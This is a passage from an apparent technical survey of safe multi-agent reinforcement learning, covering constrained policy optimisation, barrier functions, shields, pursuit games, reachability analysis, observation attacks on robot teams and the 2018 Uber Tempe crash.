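Suppose two robots each enter a junction with probability 0.2, independently, and collide if they enter together. The collision risk is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the limit is 0.1. Each robot gets more reward by crossing more often. If robot A assumes that B will stay at 0.2, A can raise its own probability to 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. B can make the same calculation about A. If both robots do this, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, two and a half times the limit.

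The problem disappears if the robots update in turn. A moves to 0.5, and B then has to satisfy 0.5 × *p* ≤ 0.1, so it must stay at 0.2.

### Updating one agent at a time

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) extends single-agent CPO in this way. In its theoretical form, it repeats the following steps:

1. The team runs its current policies. The algorithm estimates how much each joint action adds to the reward and how much each agent's action adds to that agent's cost.
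2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent changes its policy to increase the team's reward while the others keep their old policies. The new policy must stay close to the old one, and its forecast cost must be within budget.
4. The second agent does the same, but its reward estimate uses the first agent's new policy. It also has to leave room in its budget for the effects of the first agent's change, and its own change must be too small to push any other agent over budget.
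5. The remaining agents follow in turn. The team then collects new data, and the algorithm draws a new order.

The safety proof uses a bound on agent *i*'s expected cost $J^i$ when the team moves from joint policy π to $\bar\pi$:

$$J^i(\bar\pi)\;\le\;J^i(\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h).$$

$L^i$ is the forecast change in cost from agent *i*'s new policy if the other agents keep their old ones. The last term covers the error in that forecast. It is the sum, over all agents, of the largest difference between an agent's old and new policies in any state, multiplied by $\nu^i = 4\gamma A/(1-\gamma)^2$, where *A* is the largest cost advantage.

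Gu and colleagues prove that the team's reward never falls between updates and that every agent's expected cost stays within its limit. The proof assumes that the first joint policy already meets these limits and that the algorithm uses exact values for all advantages and policy differences. As in the single-agent case, the limits apply only to average cost.

The bound is too cautious to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and *A* = 1, ν is 39,600. At the junction, the unused budget is 0.06, so the policy differences can total only about 0.0000015. A robot that used this whole allowance could raise its crossing probability from 0.2 to only about 0.2007.

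The practical version of MACPO therefore limits the average policy difference over visited states and uses linear approximations of reward and cost. It also drops the ν term, so each agent forecasts its cost as if the others kept their old policies. This brings back the mistake at the junction, though in smaller steps. With the limit on policy change that Gu and colleagues used for their simulated walking robots, both crossing probabilities would reach about 0.34 in the third round, and the collision risk would be about 0.115. If an update can't satisfy the constraint, the algorithm takes a step aimed only at reducing cost, which can correct such an excess afterwards.

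### The Lagrangian variant

MAPPO-Lagrangian extends MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, by penalizing safety costs with a Lagrange multiplier, as the single-agent Lagrangian methods do. The agents still update one after another in random order. On its turn, each agent resets its multiplier and makes several passes over the data, updating its policy and then the multiplier in each pass.

This is simpler to program than MACPO and needs less computation, but the proof does not cover it. Gu and colleagues used five passes, which they note can be too few to meet the constraint early in training.

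They tested both methods on simulated robots in which each "agent" controlled some of the joints. For example, two agents might share a four-legged robot, and up to 14 controlled a pair of arms. Some tasks had walls, and others had bombs that moved along a corridor. A walking robot incurred a cost of 1 for each step it spent within 1.8 m of a wall, and a running robot incurred the same cost for each step within 9 m of a bomb.

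Both methods brought the cost close to zero on most tasks, even though they started from unsafe policies and the proof assumes safe ones. Three algorithms without constraints kept violating the limits. One of these, HAPPO, earned the highest reward on every task, and MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO. These 2021 results showed that agents with separate policies can learn to stay within a cost limit together. They provide little evidence about avoiding teammates, because the agents were joints of a single robot rather than separate robots that could meet at a junction.

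### Dividing the cost of a joint violation

Sometimes several agents cause a safety violation together. If three robots push a package into a pillar, the team may be able to measure how severe the contact was but not which robot contributed most to it. Penalizing all three equally also penalizes any robot that was only pushing the package towards the goal, and the team may learn to stop pushing.

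*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides the cost among the robots according to each one's influence. It expresses the constraint as a margin that must never become negative, such as the package's distance from an obstacle minus the required clearance. The cost of an episode is its worst breach, so each breach adds only the amount by which it exceeds the worst so far. If the package comes 1 cm too close, then 3 cm, then 2 cm, the cost rises by 1, then 2, then 0.

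The software then works backwards through a differentiable simulator to find how strongly each robot's action at that moment affected the episode's margin. If $z_i$ is the size of robot *i*'s influence and Δ*c* the new charge, the robot's cost is

$$\tilde c_i=n\,\Delta c\,\frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}.$$

With a charge of 2 and influences in the ratio 6:3:1, the three robots receive costs of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which still average 2. Each robot learns from its own cost, but all three share the same weight on cost, which depends on the team's total.

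Zheng and colleagues tested teams of three robots pushing a package around fixed obstacles, and teams of four crossing two barriers while staying within communication range. The first figure in the table is the percentage of episodes in which the team violated the shared constraint, and the second is the percentage in which it reached its goal without violating it.

| Task | MAPPO, no constraint | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
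|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle | 89.6 / 8.8 | 90.9 / 0.0 | 66.6 / 7.0 | 18.0 / 35.6 |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | 95.5 / 2.5 | 92.0 / 0.0 | 77.2 / 4.5 | 44.6 / 16.2 |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 97.4 / 1.0 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 78.8 / 2.2 | 82.6 / 3.5 |
| Connected navigation | 99.1 / 0.8 | 68.8 / 4.4 | 43.4 / 32.8 | 45.3 / 43.9 |

SafeDiSTL succeeded safely most often in every row, though MAPPO-Lagrangian violated the constraint slightly less often in the last two rows. No method was usable with three obstacles. MACPO did not deliver the package in any transport test.

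These obstacles are fixed, so the difficulty comes from the team. No robot controls the package alone, and a push that is safe with one set of teammates can be unsafe with another.

The comparison with the older methods is partly confounded because SafeDiSTL trained one policy that all robots used, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate policy for each robot, and the methods measured cost differently. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran versions of their own method that split the cost equally. The best of these reached 5.6% safe success with one transport obstacle and 12.0% in navigation, compared with 35.6% and 43.9% for the full method. Dividing the cost according to influence clearly matters on those tasks.

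It did not help in their third test, in which six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a congested city centre. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. But a version with equal shares completed 79%, and both versions almost eliminated the time over the limit. Perhaps equal shares are already about right because the regions feed the centre in similar ways.

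The influence measure also does not account for direction, so a robot pushing the package away from a pillar can receive as large a share of the cost as one pushing it closer. Zheng and colleagues leave this problem for future work, along with tasks where the simulator cannot provide the necessary derivatives.

### Barriers for larger teams

All these training methods reduce expected violations, but none checks an action before a robot executes it. A barrier function can do this, but a team needs a condition for every pair of robots, which means three conditions for three robots and 190 for twenty. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) timed a central quadratic program that corrects all the actions at once. It took 0.3 ms for three robots and 16.9 ms for twenty, which is a third of the time between decisions. The program also needs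 every robot's state and proposed action.

Graph-based barriers replace this central calculation with local ones. Each robot is a node in a graph, linked to the robots and obstacles within its sensing range. A neural network calculates the robot's barrier value from the information on those links, such as relative positions and velocities. Since every robot runs the same network on its own neighbours, the team can grow without retraining.

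An early version, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), kept collisions rare in large teams, but its success rate fell to 84% with 128 agents. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds symmetries into the network. For example, rotating a whole scene by 90 degrees should rotate every robot's action equally, so the network does not have to learn each orientation separately.

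Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) report in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that graph-based barriers have since scaled to more than a thousand agents. They point out that these learned barriers are not verified. A network can output a positive barrier value in a state from which the robots cannot avoid a collision.

Gadipudi and colleagues use a similar local network but train it with an exact central filter, which they then remove. This alone would leave the policy with no experience of near-collisions, like CBF-RL's shield-only policy. So during training they place simulated robots close to obstacles or to one another, compute the filter's response, and train the policy to imitate it. The robots never have to enter these situations through their own actions.

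In tests without the filter, robots crossed a 10 m arena with two or four fixed obstacles in the middle. With local sensing, they had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, although a third of those episodes had only one robot. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, 93% of robots reached their goals. With a multi-agent version of CBF-RL, only 11% did, and 44% of episodes had collisions.

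The researchers then tested copies of the policy trained with three robots in larger teams. Teams of up to eight had no collisions. With random starting points and goals, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes with 16 robots and in 3.3% with 20, and over 99% of robots still reached their goals. In a harder test where all robots had to cross the centre, collisions occurred only in teams of more than twelve. Most were with the fixed obstacles, around which the policy keeps its smallest margin.

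Imitating the filter accounted for most of the improvement. In a separate test with 16 robots, the full method had collisions in 7% of episodes, while the version without imitation had them in every episode. In 17 of 18 flights with teams of three or five real quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact.

### Central and decentralised shields

The robots at the junction risk a collision only because they decide independently. If they took turns, each could cross half the time and they would never collide. A central shield can arrange this because it receives both proposed actions and can block just one of them.

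A decentralised shield must restrict one robot's actions without information about what the other robot will do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how restrictive this can be, using an example in which two robots can each go or wait and the only unsafe outcome is both going at once. If each shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots must always wait, even though one could safely go while the other waits.

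Some earlier shields make central control less demanding by dividing up the work. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), several shields each guard part of the environment. A robot can cross from one part to another only if both shields allow it, and it stays where it is if the shield on the far side blocks the move. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a later version in which each robot has its own shield and nearby robots' shields merge temporarily, which reduces communication. In both designs, the robots still depend on a shared decision when they meet.

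Adalat and colleagues use promises instead. If robot B's shield guarantees that B will wait, A's shield can let A go. They call a set of such promises, one per agent, a *contract*. Before training, their software checks the whole contract at once by looking for a list of permitted actions for each agent, such that any combination of actions from these lists keeps all the promises, now and in every state that could follow. The contract is valid if such lists exist from the starting state onwards and the promises together imply the team's safety rule.

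One of their tasks has two doors that stay open only while other agents stand on pressure plates. A third agent, the runner, has to go through the doors without getting trapped. Without a contract, the runner's shield keeps it out because a teammate could step off a plate at any moment. The runner can cross if both teammates commit to staying on their plates until it reaches the goal.

In three of the six test environments, no set of independent shields can enforce the safety rules. In the other three, contracts earned more reward than independent shields and nearly as much as a shielded team with central control. During training, the software tries different valid contracts and increasingly uses those that earn the team more reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so an agent never relies on a promise that has just expired.

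The method needs a finite model of the environment, and each agent must have enough information to work out its own permitted actions. Every agent must also behave as promised. If a teammate without a shield steps off the plate, the proof no longer guarantees the runner's safety.

### Who gives way

A safe team can still divide the work of avoidance very unevenly, because nothing in its objective requires fairness. At the junction, the first robot to update crosses with probability 0.5 and the second with 0.2. An equal division would let each cross with probability 0.316, since 0.316² is about 0.1. But if the shared reward counts crossings, the unequal division earns more (0.7 per round instead of 0.63). The best choice within the budget is for one robot to cross every time and the other one time in ten.

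A shield has to divide avoidance between robots too. Xu and colleagues designed a decentralised shield for connected cars in which each car broadcasts its state and route ten times a second. Every car calculates how far apart each pair would remain if all cars now braked to a stop along their routes. The rule lets a pair use up part of that spare distance at each step, and car *i* receives the share

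$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}+\ell}{f_{ij}+f_{ji}+2\ell},$$

where $f_{ij}$ is how far car *j* lies ahead of car *i*, or zero if it is behind, and ℓ is 4.6 m, the length of a car. If one car follows another at 10 m, measured between their centres, the car behind receives 14.6/19.2 = 76%. Suppose the pair may use up 0.8 m of its spare distance. The rear car's action may then use about 0.6 m of it and the front car's about 0.2 m.

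Despite its name, this "responsibility" share is a permission to come closer, so the car with the smaller share is more restricted. The front car loses little because it is usually driving away. Xu and colleagues prove that the cars stay safe as long as the two shares add up to 1, so a designer can choose the shares for efficiency or fairness.

The cars can always fall back on braking, as Hu's drone can on its stored plans. A standstill is a reliable terminal safe set because every other car also stops. The proof assumes that all cars cooperate and move as the model predicts, and that their broadcasts arrive without delay.

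The shield prevented all collisions in simulations of a roundabout with 16 cars and an intersection with 12. Without it, the best policies collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map where they had trained and 0.59 times on the other map.

### Partners that trained elsewhere

The robots at the junction are safe as a pair, but neither is necessarily safe with a different partner. If a second team has learned the same division and the two robots that cross with probability 0.5 meet, the risk is 0.25, even though each stayed within budget with its own partner. Two of the more cautious robots would have a risk of only 0.04, but they would often wait unnecessarily.

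None of the large-team results above tests this. When Gadipudi and colleagues enlarged the team from three robots to twenty, the added robots ran copies of the same policy. *GCBF+* (2024), another graph-based barrier, reports that its safety condition holds during operation if all other agents follow the policy used in training. That shared policy lets the robots avoid one another without announcing their actions, but the condition does not cover a robot that runs a different policy, such as one from another manufacturer.

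In Yao's crowd simulations, robot policies trained among people who gave way had collisions in about half of their runs among people who ignored the robot. The simulated people followed scripts, so the result may not carry over to teams of learning agents.

A robot can protect itself by treating an unfamiliar partner as a hazard that will not help and doing all the avoiding itself, as Yao's other policies learned to do among people who ignored the robot. But if a partner at the junction might always go, a robot can cross with probability at most 0.1 to keep collisions within the limit of 10% of rounds. Two robots that both take this precaution would collide in only 1% of rounds, and each would wait in 90% of them.

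## Agents that pursue or attack the learner

An adversarial agent tries to hit the learner and can exploit anything the learner does predictably, whereas an unfamiliar teammate may fail to give way but does not intend to collide. A shield against an adversarial agent needs either an estimate of the agent's behaviour or a worst-case assumption about it.

### A shield for Pac-Man

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, built a shield for an agent that was learning this game. The method has four steps:

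1. The software watches each ghost in small mazes and counts how often it takes each direction. It keeps separate counts for different positions of Pac-Man relative to the ghost, such as near or far, north or south. The counts give the probability of each move.
2. It combines these probabilities with the layout of a new maze. The result is a Markov decision process in which Pac-Man chooses its moves and the ghosts move at random according to the counts.
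3. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in such models, finds the risk of each possible move. This is the chance that a ghost catches Pac-Man within ten steps if Pac-Man plays as safely as possible after the move.
4. The shield blocks moves that are much riskier than the safest one available.

The model leaves out the dots, which affect the score but not safety. This shrinks it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Even so, the largest maze took almost six hours of computation.

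The shield permits a move *a* only if

$$\delta\cdot \text{risk}(a)\le \min_{a'}\text{risk}(a'),$$

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, Pac-Man may take up to twice the smallest available risk. If the safest move has a 2% risk, the limit is 4%, and if every move is dangerous and the safest has a 30% risk, the limit is 60%. The rule therefore always leaves at least one move.

The table shows results over 300 training games per maze. The agent gains 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it.

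| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score by 469 points, but Pac-Man still won no games. It survived longer and collected more dots before the ghosts caught it. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Another possible cause is that the software calculates the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results, so it would miss cases where the best escape from one ghost leads straight to another.

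The unshielded agent was also a weak baseline because it had no model of the ghosts, used only three simple features of the game and was still learning. The results show how much a model of the ghosts helps during early training, but not how well a fully trained agent would play without one.

### If the ghosts change strategy

Jansen and colleagues point out that the calculated risks are only as accurate as the model of the ghosts. For example, a ghost might turn towards Pac-Man at a certain junction one time in ten during the observation period. If Pac-Man can't escape when the ghost turns, the shield calculates a 10% risk of approaching the junction. If the ghost later starts turning every time, the true risk is 100%. The shield also treats a turn as impossible if the ghost never made it during the observation period.

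Risks can add up even when the model is correct. The shield calculates the risk of each move by assuming that Pac-Man plays as safely as possible afterwards, but it then lets Pac-Man take another risk at the next step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* therefore notes that shields of this type do not guarantee any overall level of safety.

One remedy for a change of strategy is to keep updating the model. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) proposed a shield that updates its model from observations during operation, and demonstrated it on urban traffic control. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates the shield while the agent learns. Its software estimates a range for each risk. If the range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious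 shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

The method was tested on five simulated tasks. In one, an aircraft had to avoid another plane that changed altitude at random, while the hazards in the other four were fixed. The model improved most slowly in the aircraft task because learning how the other plane moved took more data.

More frequent updates did not help there. The final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the shield updated every 250 episodes, and in 7.0% when it updated every 2,000. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route, and the shield then keeps it on that route, which looks relatively safe because the shield has little data on the alternatives.

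The other plane moves randomly with fixed probabilities. A ghost that switches strategy is harder to learn, because the old observations stay in the count. If the ghost turned towards Pac-Man 100 times in the first 1,000 observations and then does so 100 times in a row, the estimated probability rises only from 10% to 18%. Discarding old observations would make the estimates adjust faster but base each one on less data.

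A shield can also work without estimating how the ghosts tend to move. For a similar game with unknown ghost behaviour, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses a shield that looks two steps ahead and assumes that a ghost may move to any neighbouring cell. This assumption holds even if the ghosts change strategy, as long as they still move one cell at a time.

### Why a longer look ahead is difficult

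The set of cells a ghost could reach, its worst-case occupancy, grows with each further step, as it did around Hu's drone. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) addressed this problem with a shield for small grid worlds. Dyna-Q learns from both real moves and moves simulated in a model. The shield checks whether the policy is safe for the next few steps. If not, it makes a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates and updates the copy with simulated moves, correcting any unsafe ones. The agent then uses the copy to choose a safe move that also makes progress.

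In one test, new obstacles blocked the path that the agent had learned. Without a shield, the agent hit them. A simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping left the agent stuck forever. The new shield, using a one-step prediction, found a way round, and the agent's paths averaged 6% longer than the shortest possible.

In a second test, a gate stayed closed until the third step. The simple shield did best because the agent waited at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. Paths with the new shield were about 6% longer. Jin and colleagues point out that the simple shield's result was lucky, because the agent would also have waited at a gate that stayed closed for much longer.

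The obstacles in these tests do not move freely. Jin and colleagues claim optimal paths only when the obstacles are static, the agent can observe the whole environment and the prediction reaches far enough ahead. For an obstacle that can move freely, they say that a hard safety guarantee would need an *over-approximating* prediction, which covers everywhere the obstacle could be. On their grids of 36 or 49 cells, an obstacle that can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three.

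### Pursuit games

Marking as unsafe every cell that an obstacle could reach is more cautious than necessary, because the obstacle can be in only one of them at a time and the learner can watch where it goes and respond. A *pursuit game* accounts for this by treating a state as safe if the learner has some way of responding that avoids capture whatever the pursuer does.

The simplest version takes place on an open plane. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) describes a game in which both players move at constant speed and can change direction instantly, and the pursuer is faster. Let the pursuer's speed be *w*, the learner's speed *v*, their starting distance *D* and the capture distance *r*. If the pursuer always heads straight for the learner, the gap closes at a rate of at least *w* − *v*, whichever way the learner runs. Capture therefore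 takes at most

$$T=\frac{D-r}{w-v}.$$

With *D* = 10 m, *r* = 0.5 m, *w* = 2 m/s and *v* = 1 m/s, *T* is 9.5 seconds. The learner can avoid capture for at most that long, by running directly away. A shield that looks five seconds ahead would classify this starting position as safe, although capture is certain.

A larger starting distance only delays capture, so no state on the plane is permanently safe and a backup manoeuvre has no terminal safe set to reach. If the hazard were fixed, the learner could simply stop. Even GUARD's ghosts are a milder threat than this pursuer.

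A learner can escape more easily if its pursuer cannot turn sharply. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied this case in the *homicidal chauffeur* game, where a fast car with a limited turning circle tries to run down a slow but agile pedestrian. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) describes it as a classic of the field, along with a version in which both players drive cars. The pedestrian can step aside at the last moment and force the car to come round again. Whether the pedestrian can keep doing this forever depends on the two speeds, the car's turning circle and how close the car must get to catch the pedestrian. A refuge that the pursuer cannot enter, like the bay in Hu's corridor, would also keep the learner safe.

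### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

For machines with realistic steering and braking, there is rarely a formula as simple as the one for *T*. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the safe states numerically. It starts with a function *l* that is zero or negative in states of failure, for example the distance between the players minus the capture distance. The computer then works backwards in time. In a simplified form with short time steps, it repeats

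$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{\,l(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{d}\,V_k(x')\Big\},\qquad V_0=l,$$

where *x* is the joint state of both players, *u* the learner's action, *d* the pursuer's action and *x′* the state that follows. $V_k(x)$ is the smallest value of *l* over the next *k* steps if both sides play perfectly. The pursuer chooses after the learner in each step, which makes the result cautious.

The states where *V* is zero or negative form the *backward reachable tube*. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines this tube as the states from which a worst-case disturbance, here the pursuer, can force a failure within the time horizon whatever the controller does. When the learner is outside the tube, the calculation also gives it an action that keeps it safe.

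On the open plane, *V* after *t* seconds is *D* − *r* − (*w* − *v*)*t*. In the example above, the tube's radius therefore grows by 1 m every second, and the tube eventually covers any starting position. If the hazard is fixed and the learner can stop, the best action is to stay still, so *V* remains equal to *l* and the tube never grows.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, which limits the standard method to systems with few variables. With 101 points per variable, the grid has about a million cells for three variables and about 10¹² for six, which is enough variables to describe two vehicles. Storing a four-byte number for each cell of the six-variable grid would take about 4 terabytes.

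*HJ-Gauss* (2026) considers a game with 15 rockets, which has 45 variables and would need a grid of about 10⁹⁰ cells. The paper's method uses random samples instead and needs about 7 megabytes of memory per iteration. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) applies a neural network to a game with two pursuers, one evader and ten variables. Such methods make larger games practical, but their results are approximate. An error near the edge of the tube can make a losing state look safe, so a guarantee also needs a proven limit on the error.

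### Opponents that learn

A real adversary may play imperfectly but learn from the agent's habits. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) compared adversaries that learn with adversaries that follow a fixed route. The agent had to cross a 6 × 6 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Two adversaries patrolled three or five cells near the goal. The third learned by the same algorithm as the agent and earned a reward for each collision.

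The table gives the collision rate over the last 100 of 2,000 training episodes, averaged over 50 runs.

| Adversary | Agent cannot see the adversary | Agent can see neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols five cells | 20% | 0% |
| Patrols three cells | 40% | 7% |
| Learns | 86% | 41% |

Letting the agent see the neighbouring cells almost solved the problem of the patrols, which followed a fixed routine. The learning adversary, which adapted as the agent changed, still caused a collision in two episodes out of five. But it also had more chances to collide, because it started in the same corner as the agent while the patrols stayed near the goal, so learning may not explain the whole difference.

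Nouwou Mindom and colleagues then tried several defences. The most cautious defence made the agent take its second-best move whenever its best move would run into the adversary. Collisions fell to about zero, but the agent stopped reaching its goal.

Another defence gave the agent extra reward based on its distance from the goal. It cut collisions to 5%, and the agent still earned an average reward of 29 per episode. The agent can earn at most 91 per episode, so that average requires reaching the goal in about a third of episodes. But a model checker put the agent's chance of reaching the goal within 100 steps at only 10%. The model that the researchers checked was probably a poor copy of the agent's behaviour.

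### Attacks on what a team observes

An attacker can disrupt agents without acting in the environment itself. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attack trained teams by altering what some of the agents observe. The attacker can only add a small error to each number that a few randomly chosen agents receive, as a faulty sensor might. It cannot change the policies or choose actions directly, but it knows the full state of the environment, the agents' policies and their *critics*, the networks that estimate future reward and cost.

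At each step, the attack first looks for actions that would make the chosen agents cause the most harm. It allows for the other agents' attempts to compensate by solving

$$\max_{a_M}\;\min_{\nu}\;Q\big(s,\,a_M,\,a_U+\nu\big).$$

Here $a_M$ are the actions of the attacked agents, $a_U$ those of the others, ν a limited correction by the others, and *Q* the critic's estimate of future safety cost. The attack then searches for small observation errors that lead the attacked agents' own policies to choose roughly those actions. A second version uses the reward critic instead, so that the team keeps performing well and the attack is harder to notice.

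Zhu and colleagues tested teams trained by four safe learning methods, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. In the task below, six agents control two robot hands that turn objects over, and the safety cost counts the steps on which one finger bends too far. The attack uses the cost critic and can change each number the agents observe by at most 0.06.

| Training method | Cost without attack | One agent attacked | Two agents | Three agents |
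|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

The team's reward was slightly higher under attack in all twelve cases, so an operator who monitored only task performance would see nothing wrong. For MACPO, random errors in three agents' observations raised the cost to 128.8, almost as much as the targeted attack did, but they also lowered the reward. The attack therefore differed from noise mainly in being harder to detect. For MAPPO-Lagrangian, random errors caused no violations, so the attack was much more harmful than noise.

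This task has no moving hazard. Zhu and colleagues also attacked a simulated running robot that must keep its distance from moving obstacles. The cost also rose there as they attacked more of the agents that control the robot's body.

They prove an upper bound on the extra cost caused by a one-step attack. It is proportional to $m^2\varepsilon$, where *m* is the number of attacked agents and ε is the largest permitted error. The measured costs rose much more slowly than the bound. For MACPO, attacking one agent added 40 to the cost and attacking three added 64, while growth proportional to *m*² would have added over 360.

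Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety rules can make teams easier to attack, because agents that trust each other to follow the rules become predictable. But all four training methods in their experiments use safety constraints, so the results cannot show whether unconstrained teams are harder to attack. Zhu and colleagues propose two defences but did not test them. One is to raise an alarm when the observed safety cost differs from the predicted one, and the other is to train the policies with altered observations. A shield might not help, because it could receive the same false readings as the policy.

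### Training against adversaries

Adversarial training prepares a policy by making it practise against an opponent that is learning to defeat it. If *J* is the agent's total reward, including penalties for violations, training looks for the policy π that does best against its worst opponent ρ:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\rho}\;J(\pi,\rho).$$

Training against an opponent gives the learner practice with dangerous situations that ordinary training rarely produces. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of drones that chase other drones, a pursuer trained against an evader that was also learning caught agile evaders more often and faster than hand-written controllers did, and it crashed much less.

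The same pursuer did significantly worse against simple evaders, and worst against one that just hovered. It had specialised in agile opponents. Here the learner is the pursuer, but a robot trained only to escape skilled pursuers could have a similar weakness around pedestrians or parked cars.

Training against the worst opponent can also make the learner too cautious. Suppose a bold delivery robot completes 98% of its trips among ordinary pedestrians and 40% when someone tries to block it, while a cautious one completes 70% and 60%. Training for the worst opponent favours the cautious robot. But if someone tries to block only one trip in a hundred, the bold robot completes about 97% of all trips and the cautious one about 70%. The choice also depends on how much harm each failure causes, which completion rates do not measure.

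The opponents also have to stay evenly matched. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026) reports that the pursuer in a game of tag improved much faster than the evader and, after several hundred rounds, won consistently. An evader that loses every round gets little information about which of its moves were better. A different way of assigning the two roles during training made the game more balanced.

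Two learning opponents can also cycle through strategies, each adapting to the other's latest one and forgetting how to counter earlier ones. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drone pursuit, lists this as a known weakness of simple self-play. Training against scripted opponents does not avoid the problem, because policies overfit to them too.

A common way to protect against forgetting is to keep training against old opponents. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each side plays half its training episodes against the other's latest policy and half against saved earlier versions. Evaders that often crash are chosen less, because they provide less useful practice. But all the saved opponents come from the same training process, so it's possible that none of them behaves like a person who stands still or wanders about.

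A fair test therefore needs opponents from outside that process. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trained driving policies with several adversarial methods and tested each policy against attacks from all the methods. Policies trained with most of the older methods did well against attacks from their own method but worse against unfamiliar ones. The policy trained with the paper's own method, which keeps searching for new and varied failures during training, did best overall and had a smaller gap between training and test results.

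## Self-driving cars among barriers, pedestrians and other vehicles

On a single trip, a self-driving car may pass a kerb, a cyclist who keeps a steady course and a driver who slows to let it merge. Its software detects and classifies objects (*perception*), forecasts where they will go (*prediction*) and chooses the car's own motion (*planning*). A failure in any of the three can lead to a crash. Some failures come from networks trained on data and others from rules that engineers wrote, and companies rarely disclose which.

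### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (44 mph).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
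|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

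The sensors detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its predictions depended on the classification. It predicted an object's path from the object's recent positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the positions recorded under the old class. An object classified as unknown had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

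At a typical walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian would have moved 1.4 m sideways between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, but the software disregarded that movement when it reclassified her. Even when a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software forecast her path wrongly because it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. The NTSB found that the design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

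At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right. This would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds, the plan was no longer possible.

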